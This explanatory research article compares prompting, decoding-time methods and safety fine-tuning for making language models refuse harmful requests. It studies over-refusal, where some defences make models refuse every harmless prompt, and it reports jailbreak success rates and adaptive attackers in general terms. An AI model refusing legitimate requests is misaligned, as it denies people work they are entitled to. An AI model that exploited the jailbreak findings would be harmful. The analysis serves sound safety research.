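# Can prompting or decoding match safety fine-tuning in language models?

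## What are prompt-only, decoding-only and fine-tuned safety, and what would it mean to match?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it is the basis of chatbots, coding assistants and software agents. Because it learns from a vast amount of human writing, it can also produce harmful text, such as instructions for a crime or working malicious code. Developers have two broad ways of preventing this. They can train the model further, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Such training is called safety fine-tuning when its aim is to reduce harmful output. Or they can leave the weights as they are and change the input text (the prompt), the way the output text is chosen (decoding), or the number of times the model reviews its own answer. Customers who rent a model over the internet often cannot change its weights, which is one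 reason people care whether prompts and decoding rules can achieve the same result as fine-tuning.

### The next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is then a product of these steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains:

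$$p_\theta(u_1 u_2 \cdots u_n) = p_\theta(u_1)\; p_\theta(u_2 \mid u_1)\; p_\theta(u_3 \mid u_1 u_2) \cdots p_\theta(u_n \mid u_1 \cdots u_{n-1})$$

Here u₁ to uₙ are the tokens in order, and θ are the weights. To generate an answer, software draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text so far includes both the operator's instructions and the user's question, so the instructions can affect the answer.

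A base model is trained only to predict text, so it has no particular tendency to answer questions. When Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continues with George W. Bush, then drifts into state governors, gambling law and calendar trivia, much as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Models with such training are usually called *aligned*. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the term for models whose later training aims at helpful, honest and harmless output, including refusals of requests that break the developer's policies.

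### Four places to intervene

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get into a neighbour's email account without the password. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the reply has only two possible first tokens: "Sure", which leads to help and has probability 0.6, and "Sorry", which leads to a refusal and has probability 0.4.

Safety fine-tuning changes the parameters θ. The fine-tuned model might give "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 for the same question, without extra text in the prompt or extra processing when it answers.

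A prompt-only method adds text to the model's input, such as rules, reminders, or a few example refusals. This text often goes in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message. The added text doesn't change the model's weights, but it does change the probabilities of its possible outputs.

A decoding-time method leaves the main model's weights fixed and changes how its output is generated or selected. One version acts on each token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the common form, in which a score r from some auxiliary scorer reweights the original probabilities:

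$$p'(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\exp\big(w\, r(x, y_{1:t})\big)$$

The number w sets how heavily the score counts. If w·r is 0 for "Sure" and 2 for "Sorry", the weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × 7.39 ≈ 2.96, and after rescaling "Sorry" has a probability of 83%. Another version, best-of-N, samples N complete answers and returns the one rated highest by a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. With N = 8, the probability that at least one answer is a refusal is 1 − 0.6⁸, or 98%. If the reward model always prefers the refusal, this matches the fine-tuned model in the example, but it requires generating eight answers. Activation steering also belongs in this category. It adds a fixed direction to the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token.

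The last place to intervene is after the model has drafted an answer. In self-correction, the model evaluates and revises its own draft without outside feedback or further training, so a draft that began with "Sure" can still become a refusal. Operators can also add a separate classifier to any of these setups to block bad requests or answers.

### How safety fine-tuning changes the weights

Supervised fine-tuning continues the original next-token training on requests paired with good answers. For safety, some of the pairs are harmful requests with refusals. The training raises the probability of each token in the demonstrated answer. A small number of safe examples can greatly reduce harmful answers. In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to finance, and the model gave harmful answers to 38.4% of harmful requests. With 100 safe examples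 mixed into the training data, it gave harmful answers to 0.7%.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better. Unlike a demonstration, a pair includes an example of what to avoid. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from May 2023. It makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable than they were under the model before this training. It needs no separate reward model.

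Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts by training a reward model on human comparisons of answers. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to favor answers that scored well, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the starting model. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what people want. Lambert warns that with enough optimization against the reward model, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

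Developers commonly run these stages in sequence, and safety need not improve at every one. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the 7B base model gave harmful help 39.0% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct version reduced this to 3.0%. The rate rose after DPO, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, stood at 3.9%. On AILuminate, a different set, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% but was 9.8% in the final model. Whether a prompt matches "the fine-tuned model" therefore depends on the checkpoint used, since a prompt could equal the released model and still fall short of a checkpoint from two stages earlier.

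### Where the boundary blurs

Much of the literature describes methods that leave the model's weights alone as "training-free", but these methods often depend on training done elsewhere. Best-of-N needs a trained reward model. *RISA* (2026) notes more generally that methods applied at answering time may rely on separately trained components. In emulated fine-tuning, which *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes, an aligned model and its reference model supply the signal that steers a third, unaligned model, so the method still relies on safety training done on another model.

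*InferAligner* is a clear example of a hybrid. It steers a model with little safety training by adding directions to its activations. It computes these directions from LLaMA 2 Chat, which had been through several rounds of supervised and reinforcement training. On plain harmful requests, the method cut harmful answers to 0.0% in all three domains tested. Wang and colleagues describe it as training-free and say it can work without an aligned donor model, but these results used one. Reviewers disagree on how to classify such hybrids. SafeDecoding, for example, mixes in the token probabilities of a specially fine-tuned "expert" model. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) classify it under fine-tuning in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, while Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify it under decoding controls.

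The main model may already be safety-tuned. Pan and colleagues report that training-free methods can match or exceed fine-tuning, but their own test used Llama-2-7b-chat. Without any added method, that model already responded safely to 99.78% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard list of harmful instructions, so there was almost no room for improvement on that list. The result shows what these methods add to a safety-tuned model, but very little about how well they could replace the tuning. The survey also acknowledges that the models it covers might need prior fine-tuning.

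Prompting also depends on training, because a rule in the prompt helps only if the model follows it, and models mostly learn to do this in training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that prompting becomes more effective as models get better at following instructions and at giving safety instructions due priority (some developers train that priority directly, as an instruction hierarchy). On the finance model from *InferAligner*, Self-Reminder, a prompt that surrounds the user's question with requests to behave responsibly, lowered harmful answers only from 38.4% to 25.0%, and a prompt to put harmlessness before helpfulness lowered them to 21.3%. On a sister model tuned for mathematics, the harmlessness-first prompt lowered them from 36.8% to 7.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this model's better reasoning helped it follow the prompt.

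Those are small models from 2024. When Mia and colleagues tried Self-Reminder on the much newer Qwen3.5-4B, harmful answers fell from 3.67% to 1.01%, but that model had already been safety-trained. "Prompting versus fine-tuning" can therefore refer to two different comparisons. The first compares a prompted base or weakly trained model with a safety-tuned one. The second starts with a safety-tuned model and tests whether a prompt adds as much as further tuning would. Success in the second comparison is not evidence of success in the first.

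Each family's requirements also determine who can use it. Safety training takes computing power, data and access to the training pipeline. Pan and colleagues mark every method that acts during decoding as unusable on closed models, but plain best-of-N can be used on them because it needs only finished answers. Logits, in the table, are the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities.

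| Family | Weight access | Logit access | Helper model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Yes, to change them | Yes, during training | Reward model, for reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Prompt-only | No | No | No | No; a few written examples at most |
| Token-level decoding | No, if logits are available | Yes | Usually a scorer or a tuned model | Only for the helper |
| Best-of-N | No | No | Reward model | Only for the reward model |
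| Activation steering | Yes, to read and alter activations | No | Sometimes a safety-tuned donor | Small sets of harmful and harmless prompts |
| Self-correction | No | No | No | No |

### What to measure

The unsafe rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge, nowadays usually another language model, rates as giving harmful help. Latif and colleagues define it as an expected value:

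$$R_j^s(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[h_j(x, y)\big]$$

The unsafe rate is the average score over harmful requests x drawn from a collection D. For each request, the model with weights θ and system prompt s writes an answer y, which scores 1 if judge j finds real assistance in it and 0 otherwise. The rate depends on the judge, the requests and the generation settings as well as on the weights. For example, turning on the "thinking" mode of the 1.7B version of Qwen3, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% with the weights unchanged. The rate also depends on which text the judge grades, since visible reasoning can contain harmful help even when the model refuses in its final answer.

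The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the harmful output or action the attacker wanted. Most such attacks are jailbreaks, prompts built to get past a model's refusals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates are between unlike quantities. They say two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Rates based on different numbers of tries, for example, can differ widely even for the same attack on the same model. An attack that works 2% of the time on a single try will work at least once in 50 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

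Neither rate measures how a model responds to harmless requests. Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, and its rate is the share of such requests that the model refuses. Utility is how well the model answers harmless requests. Mia and colleagues average scores for relevance, quality and helpfulness, while *InferAligner* uses accuracy on finance, medical and mathematics tests.

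A safety comparison needs the over-refusal rate as well as the attack success rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose two models each receive 200 attacks and 200 harmless questions. Model A resists 190 of the attacks and refuses 10 of the harmless questions, so its attack success rate and over-refusal rate are both 5%. Model B responds to every input with "Sorry, I can't help with that", so its attack success rate is 0% and its over-refusal rate is 100%. Ranking the models by attack success rate alone would put Model B first, even though it never answers a question.

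In tests by Mia and colleagues, two published defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, had an attack success rate of 0% on both models tried, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a collection built around questions that merely sound dangerous. Milder versions of this trade-off are common. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that defences applied to reasoning models at answering time either reduced attack success while raising over-refusal or had little effect. A defence's over-refusal rate also can't be assumed to carry over to a new setting, since *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same safety reminder behaved very differently across models and datasets.

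### Three meanings of "match"

**Equal on ordinary requests.** In the least demanding sense, two methods match if they have the same unsafe rate on undisguised harmful requests at equal over-refusal. Many methods have an adjustable setting, such as w in the formula above, the strength of steering or the strictness of a prompt. A fair test adjusts these settings until both methods refuse the same share of harmless questions, then compares unsafe rates. Without that condition, nearly any method can match. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, a prompt-only, an activation-steering and an output-checking method all scored between 99% and 100% on AdvBench, but they refused 15.94%, 0.80% and 36.12% of harmless questions, respectively.

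**Equal after a shift in inputs.** Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or setting a method was built on and those in actual use, such as another language or a much longer conversation. It can weaken both prompted and fine-tuned safety. Barez and colleagues point out that models follow instructions less reliably over many turns, which makes prompts less effective, and that later fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring back behaviour that safety training had suppressed.

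**Equal against an adaptive attacker.** A static attack comes from a fixed list or a generic method, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against a particular defence. Good results on plain harmful requests are a poor guide to how a model will handle either kind of attack. The undefended agents that Mia and colleagues tested gave harmful help on 2.51% or 3.67% of such requests, depending on the underlying model, but nine known jailbreak methods succeeded 34.00% of the time on average against an undefended agent. Adding example refusals to the prompt cut the success rate of three of these methods to 0%, but a fourth still succeeded 66.00% of the time. An adaptive attacker who knows the generic methods can choose the best of them, and so should succeed at least 66% of the time against that prompt.

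## Can a well-written prompt make a model as safe as safety training does?

Safety training sets a high standard for prompting to match on plain harmful requests. In the OLMo 3 audit by Latif and colleagues, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.9% in the final Instruct model, and was 3.0% after the supervised stage alone. A prompt applied to the base model would have to prevent nine in ten of its harmful answers to match the final model.

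The target is imprecise because each rate rests on one answer to each of 436 requests. A rate of 3.0% means 13 harmful answers, and 3.9% means 17. A second run of the supervised checkpoint with the same settings gave 3.9% instead of 3.0%, so the supervised and final models may not differ on this measure. The choice of judge affects the rates more. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, which marks whether an answer fulfils the request, the rate was 55.4% for the base model, 14.2% after the supervised stage and 24.1% for the final model. By that count, full training removed only a little over half of the harmful answers.

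The base model's score is also hard to interpret. Latif and colleagues gave it each request as raw text to continue, while the later checkpoints received theirs in a chat format. A base model that drifts off topic can't give much harmful help, so some of its "safe" answers are probably failures to answer. There is weak evidence for this from a version of OLMo 3 that its developers made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. That version was trained on general tasks and gave harmful help on 55.7% of requests, though the checkpoints differ in training data and objectives. If this explanation is right, a prompt that turns a base model into a competent assistant could make it more harmful, unless the prompt also makes it refuse harmful requests.

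### An assistant made by prompting alone

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt intended to make a model as safe as safety training does. The prompt opens with a fixed text, adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2-chat, that describes a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant. Three example questions with answers follow. The user's question comes last, in the same layout, so the natural continuation is an answer in the same style.

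One example is about renewable energy, and another is a role-play about questioning a suspect without violating their rights. In the third, a user wants to take cruel revenge on a friend who stole money. The answer Lin and colleagues wrote for it comforts the user, states what is wrong with the idea and suggests constructive steps, rather than flatly refusing. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long and never changes, so an operator can process it once and store the result.

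The idea came from measuring what tuning changes. Lin and colleagues had a tuned chat model write an answer, always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the corresponding base model the text so far and checked where it ranked the tuned model's choice. For Llama-2-7b-chat, 77.7% of the tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues call the remaining 7.8%, which the base model would have been unlikely to produce, "shifted". Across three pairs of base and tuned models, they put the shifted share at 5–7%. Many of the shifted tokens were words of style or caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot".

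Lin and colleagues read this as support for the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2023. On this view, a model gains its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and later tuning mostly teaches it to respond like an assistant. If so, a prompt that gets the model to respond that way should achieve much of what tuning does.

For safety, though, the share of shifted tokens is a poor measure, because a single token can determine whether a model refuses or gives a harmful answer. In the earlier example of the neighbour's email account, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4. Safety tuning makes "Sorry" the first choice, which decides whether the user gets the instructions. But the base model already ranked "Sorry" second, so by Lin and colleagues' definition that position isn't shifted. The base model is also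 given the tuned model's own words up to each position. Agreement late in a refusal therefore shows that a base model can continue a refusal, but is little evidence that it would have started one. The measurement does suggest that base models can produce refusals, and that a prompt may be enough to elicit them.

URIAL's own safety scores are better evidence. Lin and colleagues gave the models 200 malicious or red-team requests, and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 (least safe) to 5 (safest). A dash marks a combination they did not report.

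| Setup | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain template | 1.57 | – | 1.50 |
| Base model, ordinary examples | 1.97 | – | – |
| Base model, examples retrieved to resemble the question | 2.17 | – | – |
| URIAL, one example | – | – | 4.88 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.29 | 4.92 | 4.96 |
| URIAL, eight examples | 4.97 | 5.00 | – |
| Official tuned model | 5.00 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

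These are large gains for a thousand tokens of text. Ordinary examples barely helped, so the safety came from the fixed text Lin and colleagues added, their restyled answers, or both. The 70B model scored 4.88 even though the only example in its prompt was the one about renewable energy, which didn't show how to handle a harmful request.

On the smallest Llama model, the match is less complete than it looks, because an average doesn't show how the harm is spread across answers. If every answer had scored either 1 or 5, an average of 4.29 would mean that about 18% of the answers were fully unsafe, and 4.97 would mean less than 1%. Raising the average from 4.29 to 4.97 took five more examples, one of them about safety, which doubled the length of the prompt and lowered the helpfulness score from 4.22 to 4.08.

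URIAL beat the official tuned model only on Mistral-7B, and Mistral's Instruct models are a weak standard for safety. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a later version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Llama-2-chat is a stronger standard, and URIAL came close to it but did not beat it. Lin and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal systematically, but they give an example in which the tuned Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery.

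### The second turn

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL more broadly, comparing prompted base models with their official tuned versions on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. On the first turn, the prompted models scored respectably but beat the tuned ones in only two cases, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On the second turn, the tuned models scored higher in every case. Llama-3-8B with URIAL scored 6.84 on the first turn and 4.65 on the second, against 8.29 and 7.42 for the tuned version. The base model of GPT-4 scored 7.96 and 5.04, against 8.96 and 9.03 for the tuned version.

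Official tuned models are trained on far more than three examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on equal amounts of data. They took examples from one high-quality set and either put them in the prompt or fine-tuned the base model on the same number. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods had almost identical first-turn scores up to about 50 examples. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting was ahead between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to catch up. This is the main evidence for parity, and it covers only small amounts of data and a single turn. On the second turn, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models scored below the base model given no examples.

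The likely cause is that every example in the prompt had only one turn. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's examples to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the official tuned model's 7.73. Fine-tuning had also used single-turn examples, but its benefit carried over to the second turn.

Some of URIAL's success also came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token, with a penalty on repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 without any examples, close to the 7.00 it scored with URIAL. The tuned model scored about the same under every setting tried.

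Zhao and colleagues showed that behaviour learned from a prompt can stay tied to the form of the examples, which is a reason to test safety over several turns before relying on a single-turn score. They used MT-Bench, which measures how well a model follows instructions, and did not test safety, so their result doesn't show that a prompted base model becomes unsafe in its second answer.

### How a safety prompt raises the odds of a refusal

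Most operators start from a model that already follows instructions, and their safety prompts are shorter than URIAL's. A self-reminder surrounds the user's question, so some of its text comes right before the answer. In-context refusals are sample exchanges in which the assistant declines a harmful request, and they rely on the model's tendency to continue a pattern. Operators can combine self-reminders with in-context refusals, though *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes the interaction between examples and system prompts as unexplored.

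All of these prompts act on the same quantity. For a request x and a safety prompt s, the prompt multiplies the odds of a refusal by some factor K:

$$\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid s,x)}{p_\theta(\text{help}\mid s,x)} \;=\; K_s(x)\;\frac{p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid x)}{p_\theta(\text{help}\mid x)}$$

In the email example, the model initially refuses 40% of the time. To raise that to the fine-tuned model's 98%, the prompt must multiply the odds of a refusal by a K of about 73. If K were the same for every request, the refusal rate would rise from 0.1% to 7% for an ordinary harmless question and from 5% to 79% for a harmless question that sounds dangerous. A good safety prompt therefore needs a K that is large for harmful requests and close to 1 for harmless ones, which depends on whether the model can tell them apart.

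Safety prompts seem to push a model towards refusal in general. Latif and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zheng and colleagues in which explicit safety prompts shifted the model's internal representations towards refusal. A test by Zhao and colleagues suggests that examples in a prompt also have a general effect. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, URIAL's three sample answers without their questions scored 6.94, nearly as much as the full question-and-answer pairs (6.99). The questions alone scored 5.90, which was worse than no examples. The model seems to pick up the style of the answers more than the link between question and answer. If refusals work the same way, sample refusals would teach a model more about how to refuse than about when to do so.

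### Prompts that training writes

Developers can use an algorithm to search for a prompt instead of writing one by hand. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), from 2024, searches for a suffix that keeps the model safe under jailbreaks. Other methods optimize vectors instead of words. A model first converts each token of a written prompt into a vector from a fixed table. A soft prompt is a short list of such vectors that training adjusts freely, so they need not correspond to any words. DRO, also from 2024, trains a soft prompt using a direction in the model's internal states that is associated with refusal.

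Soft prompts don't change the model's weights, but they otherwise resemble fine-tuning. Training them requires examples, as well as access to the model's internals to compute how each vector should change. A customer using a closed model through an ordinary chat interface can write a system prompt but can't train or insert a soft prompt.

The system in *HiRoute* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first decides whether a request needs a safety prompt. A small trained network, the router, reads the main model's internal states and estimates the probability that the request is safe. If the estimate is above 0.95, the main model answers without a safety prompt. Otherwise the system adds a prompt made of 20 trained vectors. Fifteen are the same for every risky request. The other five are a blend of separate prompts for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy violations and violence, weighted by the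 router's score for each. If the router gives cybercrime 0.6, privacy 0.2 and the others almost nothing, the blend is about three quarters cybercrime and one quarter privacy.

Chen and colleagues trained the vectors on 2,200 examples with DPO, the preference method that developers also use to train model weights. They tested HiRoute, RPO and DRO on three instruction-tuned models. The unsafe rates below are averages over three sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the over-refusal rates are for XSTest.

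| Added prompt | Mistral-7B: unsafe / over-refusal | Vicuna-7B: unsafe / over-refusal | Zephyr-7B: unsafe / over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% / 1.2% | 8.2% / 1.3% | 59.8% / 3.0% |
| RPO | 8.5% / 40.5% | 3.6% / 23.3% | 8.1% / 36.5% |
| DRO | 9.3% / 18.0% | 3.8% / 14.5% | 10.6% / 16.8% |
| HiRoute | 6.8% / 2.5% | 2.3% / 3.0% | 5.2% / 7.0% |

With RPO and DRO, K is large for nearly everything. They prevented most of the harm on Mistral and Zephyr, but they also made the models refuse many harmless questions. HiRoute largely avoided this, probably because its router keeps the safety prompt away from requests it classifies as safe. In a validation test on Mistral, lowering the router's threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 raised the unsafe rate on JailbreakBench from 5.0% to 18.0%.

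The content of the prompt also involved a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. With only a shared prompt, Mistral answered 91.5% of risky requests safely, but Chen and colleagues' judge rated those safe answers 5.3 for helpfulness. With only the prompts for separate risks, helpfulness was 7.4, but the share of safe answers fell to 71.0%. Specific guidance produces a better explanation or a lawful alternative, but it stops less harm than a general warning.

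HiRoute is good evidence that a model can become much safer while its weights stay frozen. It isn't evidence that a well-written prompt can do this, because HiRoute uses a soft prompt that nobody wrote, and a trained classifier decides when to use it. It also doesn't settle whether soft prompts match safety fine-tuning, because Chen and colleagues compared HiRoute with other prompts and a decoding method, but not with safety-tuned versions of the same models.

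### A prompted model against a safety-tuned one

An experiment from Harvard's course CS 2881r, on AI alignment and safety, directly compared written prompts with safety training. It used two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model whose outputs were used to train smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B had no extensive safety training, while RealSafe-R1-8B had further training designed to reduce harmful output and preserve its reasoning.

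The experimenter wrote three kinds of system prompt. The "minimal" prompt described, in a few sentences, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant that refuses unsafe requests briefly. The "principles" prompt listed eight general values, such as respecting privacy and putting harmlessness first. The "rules" prompt gave about thirty lines of specific instructions, sorted by subject. The prompts could be used alone or combined. Including an empty prompt, this made eight settings for each of the two models, or sixteen in all.

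In each setting, the models received 400 requests from OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. A model should refuse the 200 toxic requests and answer the other 200, which consist of 150 borderline requests and 50 harder ones. The models also received 100 MMLU-Pro questions that test knowledge and reasoning. The experimenter ran everything three times with fresh samples.

Every system prompt greatly increased DeepSeek's refusals of toxic requests. None matched RealSafe's refusal rate, but suitable prompts came within 5% of it. The prompted model also refused far fewer harmless requests than RealSafe, with a fifth to a tenth as many refusals on the borderline set and about half as many on the hard set. RealSafe refused 98–100% of the hard set, so the prompted model still refused roughly half of those harmless requests.

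More detailed prompts weren't clearly better. On DeepSeek, the minimal prompt produced more over-refusal than the others, perhaps because a vague instruction to avoid harm doesn't specify which requests are harmful. Prompts based on principles and prompts based on rules showed no consistent difference. In a smaller test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, system prompts increased refusals of both toxic and harmless requests. On the hard set, principles gave the least over-refusal for GPT-4o and Claude, and rules gave the least for Gemini. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore need rewriting for another.

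The experiment's biggest weakness is that its two main models differ in their base model as well as their safety training. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B builds on Qwen3-8B, and RealSafe builds on Llama-3.1-8B, so some of the gap in either direction could come from the base models. The experimenter chose the pair because both were available through an online service, and acknowledged that a matched pair would be better.

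There were also only three runs, and over-refusal varied a lot between them, so small differences between prompt styles mean little. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between the two models, which was about 50 percentage points. With 50 requests and a refusal rate near 50%, the standard error of one run is about 7 points. The reasoning scores can't be compared because DeepSeek often hit the token limit before it finished its answer.

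None of the harmful requests used jailbreaks. The comparison also did not hold over-refusal equal, since RealSafe refused more of the toxic requests than the prompted model but also far more of the harmless ones. An operator who cares mainly about toxic requests would still choose RealSafe, but one who also needs useful answers would have good reason to choose the prompted model.

### Whether over-refusal favours prompts

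The case for prompting here rests on RealSafe's heavy over-refusal, so it matters whether that is typical of safety training. Several recent experiments produced something similar. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, the base for the model prompted in the Harvard experiment, to refuse harmful political requests. Its average unsafe rate over a broader range of harms fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, while its over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), safety tuning made two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters resist more than 90% of harmful requests, but they also refused over 20% of requests that only looked toxic.

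*Discern Truth from Falsehood* also offers an explanation. Training a model to refuse one request raises the probability that it refuses others, roughly in proportion to how similar the model's internal representations of the requests are. The increase is therefore large for a harmless question that resembles a harmful one. A prompt has a form of the same difficulty with K.

The training data strongly affect how often a safety-tuned model refuses harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8B model only on adversarial harmful requests. The attack success rate on one jailbreak set fell from 11.5% to between 2.1% and 3.1%. However, refusals of harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. Based on a control experiment, the researchers concluded that the adversarial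 data caused the rise, not fine-tuning itself.

Chen and colleagues' results include a case that reverses the Harvard result, with the trained model far less prone to over-refusal than the prompted one. Vicuna-7B, a supervised fine-tune of Llama 2, had an unsafe rate of 8.2% with no safety prompt and refused 1.3% of the harmless questions in XSTest. Mistral-7B with the RPO prompt had nearly the same unsafe rate, 8.5%, but refused 40.5%. These are again different underlying models, so neither comparison proves much about training and prompting in general. Together they make it hard to believe that over-refusal is specific to training or that prompts naturally avoid it.

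### The same model, prompted and tuned

Only a comparison that starts from the same model can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming work included both a prompted model and one trained by reinforcement learning. In the finance results from *InferAligner*, LLaMA 2 gave 0.7% harmful answers after training on a hundred safe examples, against 21.3% with the better of two safety prompts. Training clearly worked better there, but the model was small, is now old, and was poor at following instructions in its prompt.

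Prompting did better in URIAL's test on Llama-2-7B, a model of the same generation. URIAL gave the original base model long prompts with worked examples, and with eight examples that model nearly equalled Llama-2-chat. The *InferAligner* prompts were short instructions to a specialised model. The two tests also used different requests and measures, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. Still, a weak result from a two-line reminder clearly doesn't show the limit of what a prompt can do.

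OLMo 3 would allow a much better test, since its developers have published the base model and the checkpoint after each stage of training. A researcher could give the base model a URIAL-style prompt, run the same 436 requests under the same judge, and see how far the rate falls from 39.0%. The researcher would also need to run XSTest on both the prompted base model and the tuned checkpoints, because Latif and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The test should also include a second turn, where prompting did worst in Zhao and colleagues' comparison.

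## Can decoding alone reproduce a safety-trained model in principle?

For one standard kind of safety training, a decoder can sample from exactly the training's target distribution without changing the model's weights. But the decoder needs either hard-to-estimate information or a number of sampled answers that can become enormous.

### The distribution that training aims at

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model (the reference model, π_ref), has an exact objective. For a request x, it seeks the distribution of answers π that maximises

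$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here r is the reward, and β sets how heavily drift is penalized. The KL divergence measures the drift and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the problem that DPO, reinforcement learning and several decoding methods are all meant to solve.

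The optimum takes only a few lines to derive. Define a new distribution by multiplying each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substituting this for r in the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

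$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on π. It is smallest, at zero, when π = π*, so the "tilted" distribution π* is the unique optimum. (*EXACT* (2026) reaches the same result with a Lagrange multiplier.)

Suppose 30% of a model's answers to some request are harmful, the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and β = 0.5. The odds of a safe answer then rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.39, and the harmful share falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 7.39), or about 5.5%. A smaller β would lower that share further.

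Real training only approximates this optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, is one approximate optimiser among others. Developers also run supervised fine-tuning, which can teach refusals that the reference model would almost never produce. Matching π* therefore reproduces an idealised version of one training stage, and a released model may be safer or less safe than π*.

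### Sampling from it with frozen weights

In the simplest exact method, the decoder draws a complete answer from the original model and accepts it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). If it rejects the answer, it draws again. In the example, it accepts every safe answer and 13.5% of harmful ones, so 5.5% of the accepted answers are harmful, exactly as in π*. This takes 1.35 draws on average. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of draws needed depends on the largest ratio between an answer's probability under π* and under π_ref. That ratio can grow exponentially with the length of the answer, even when no single token's probability more than doubles.

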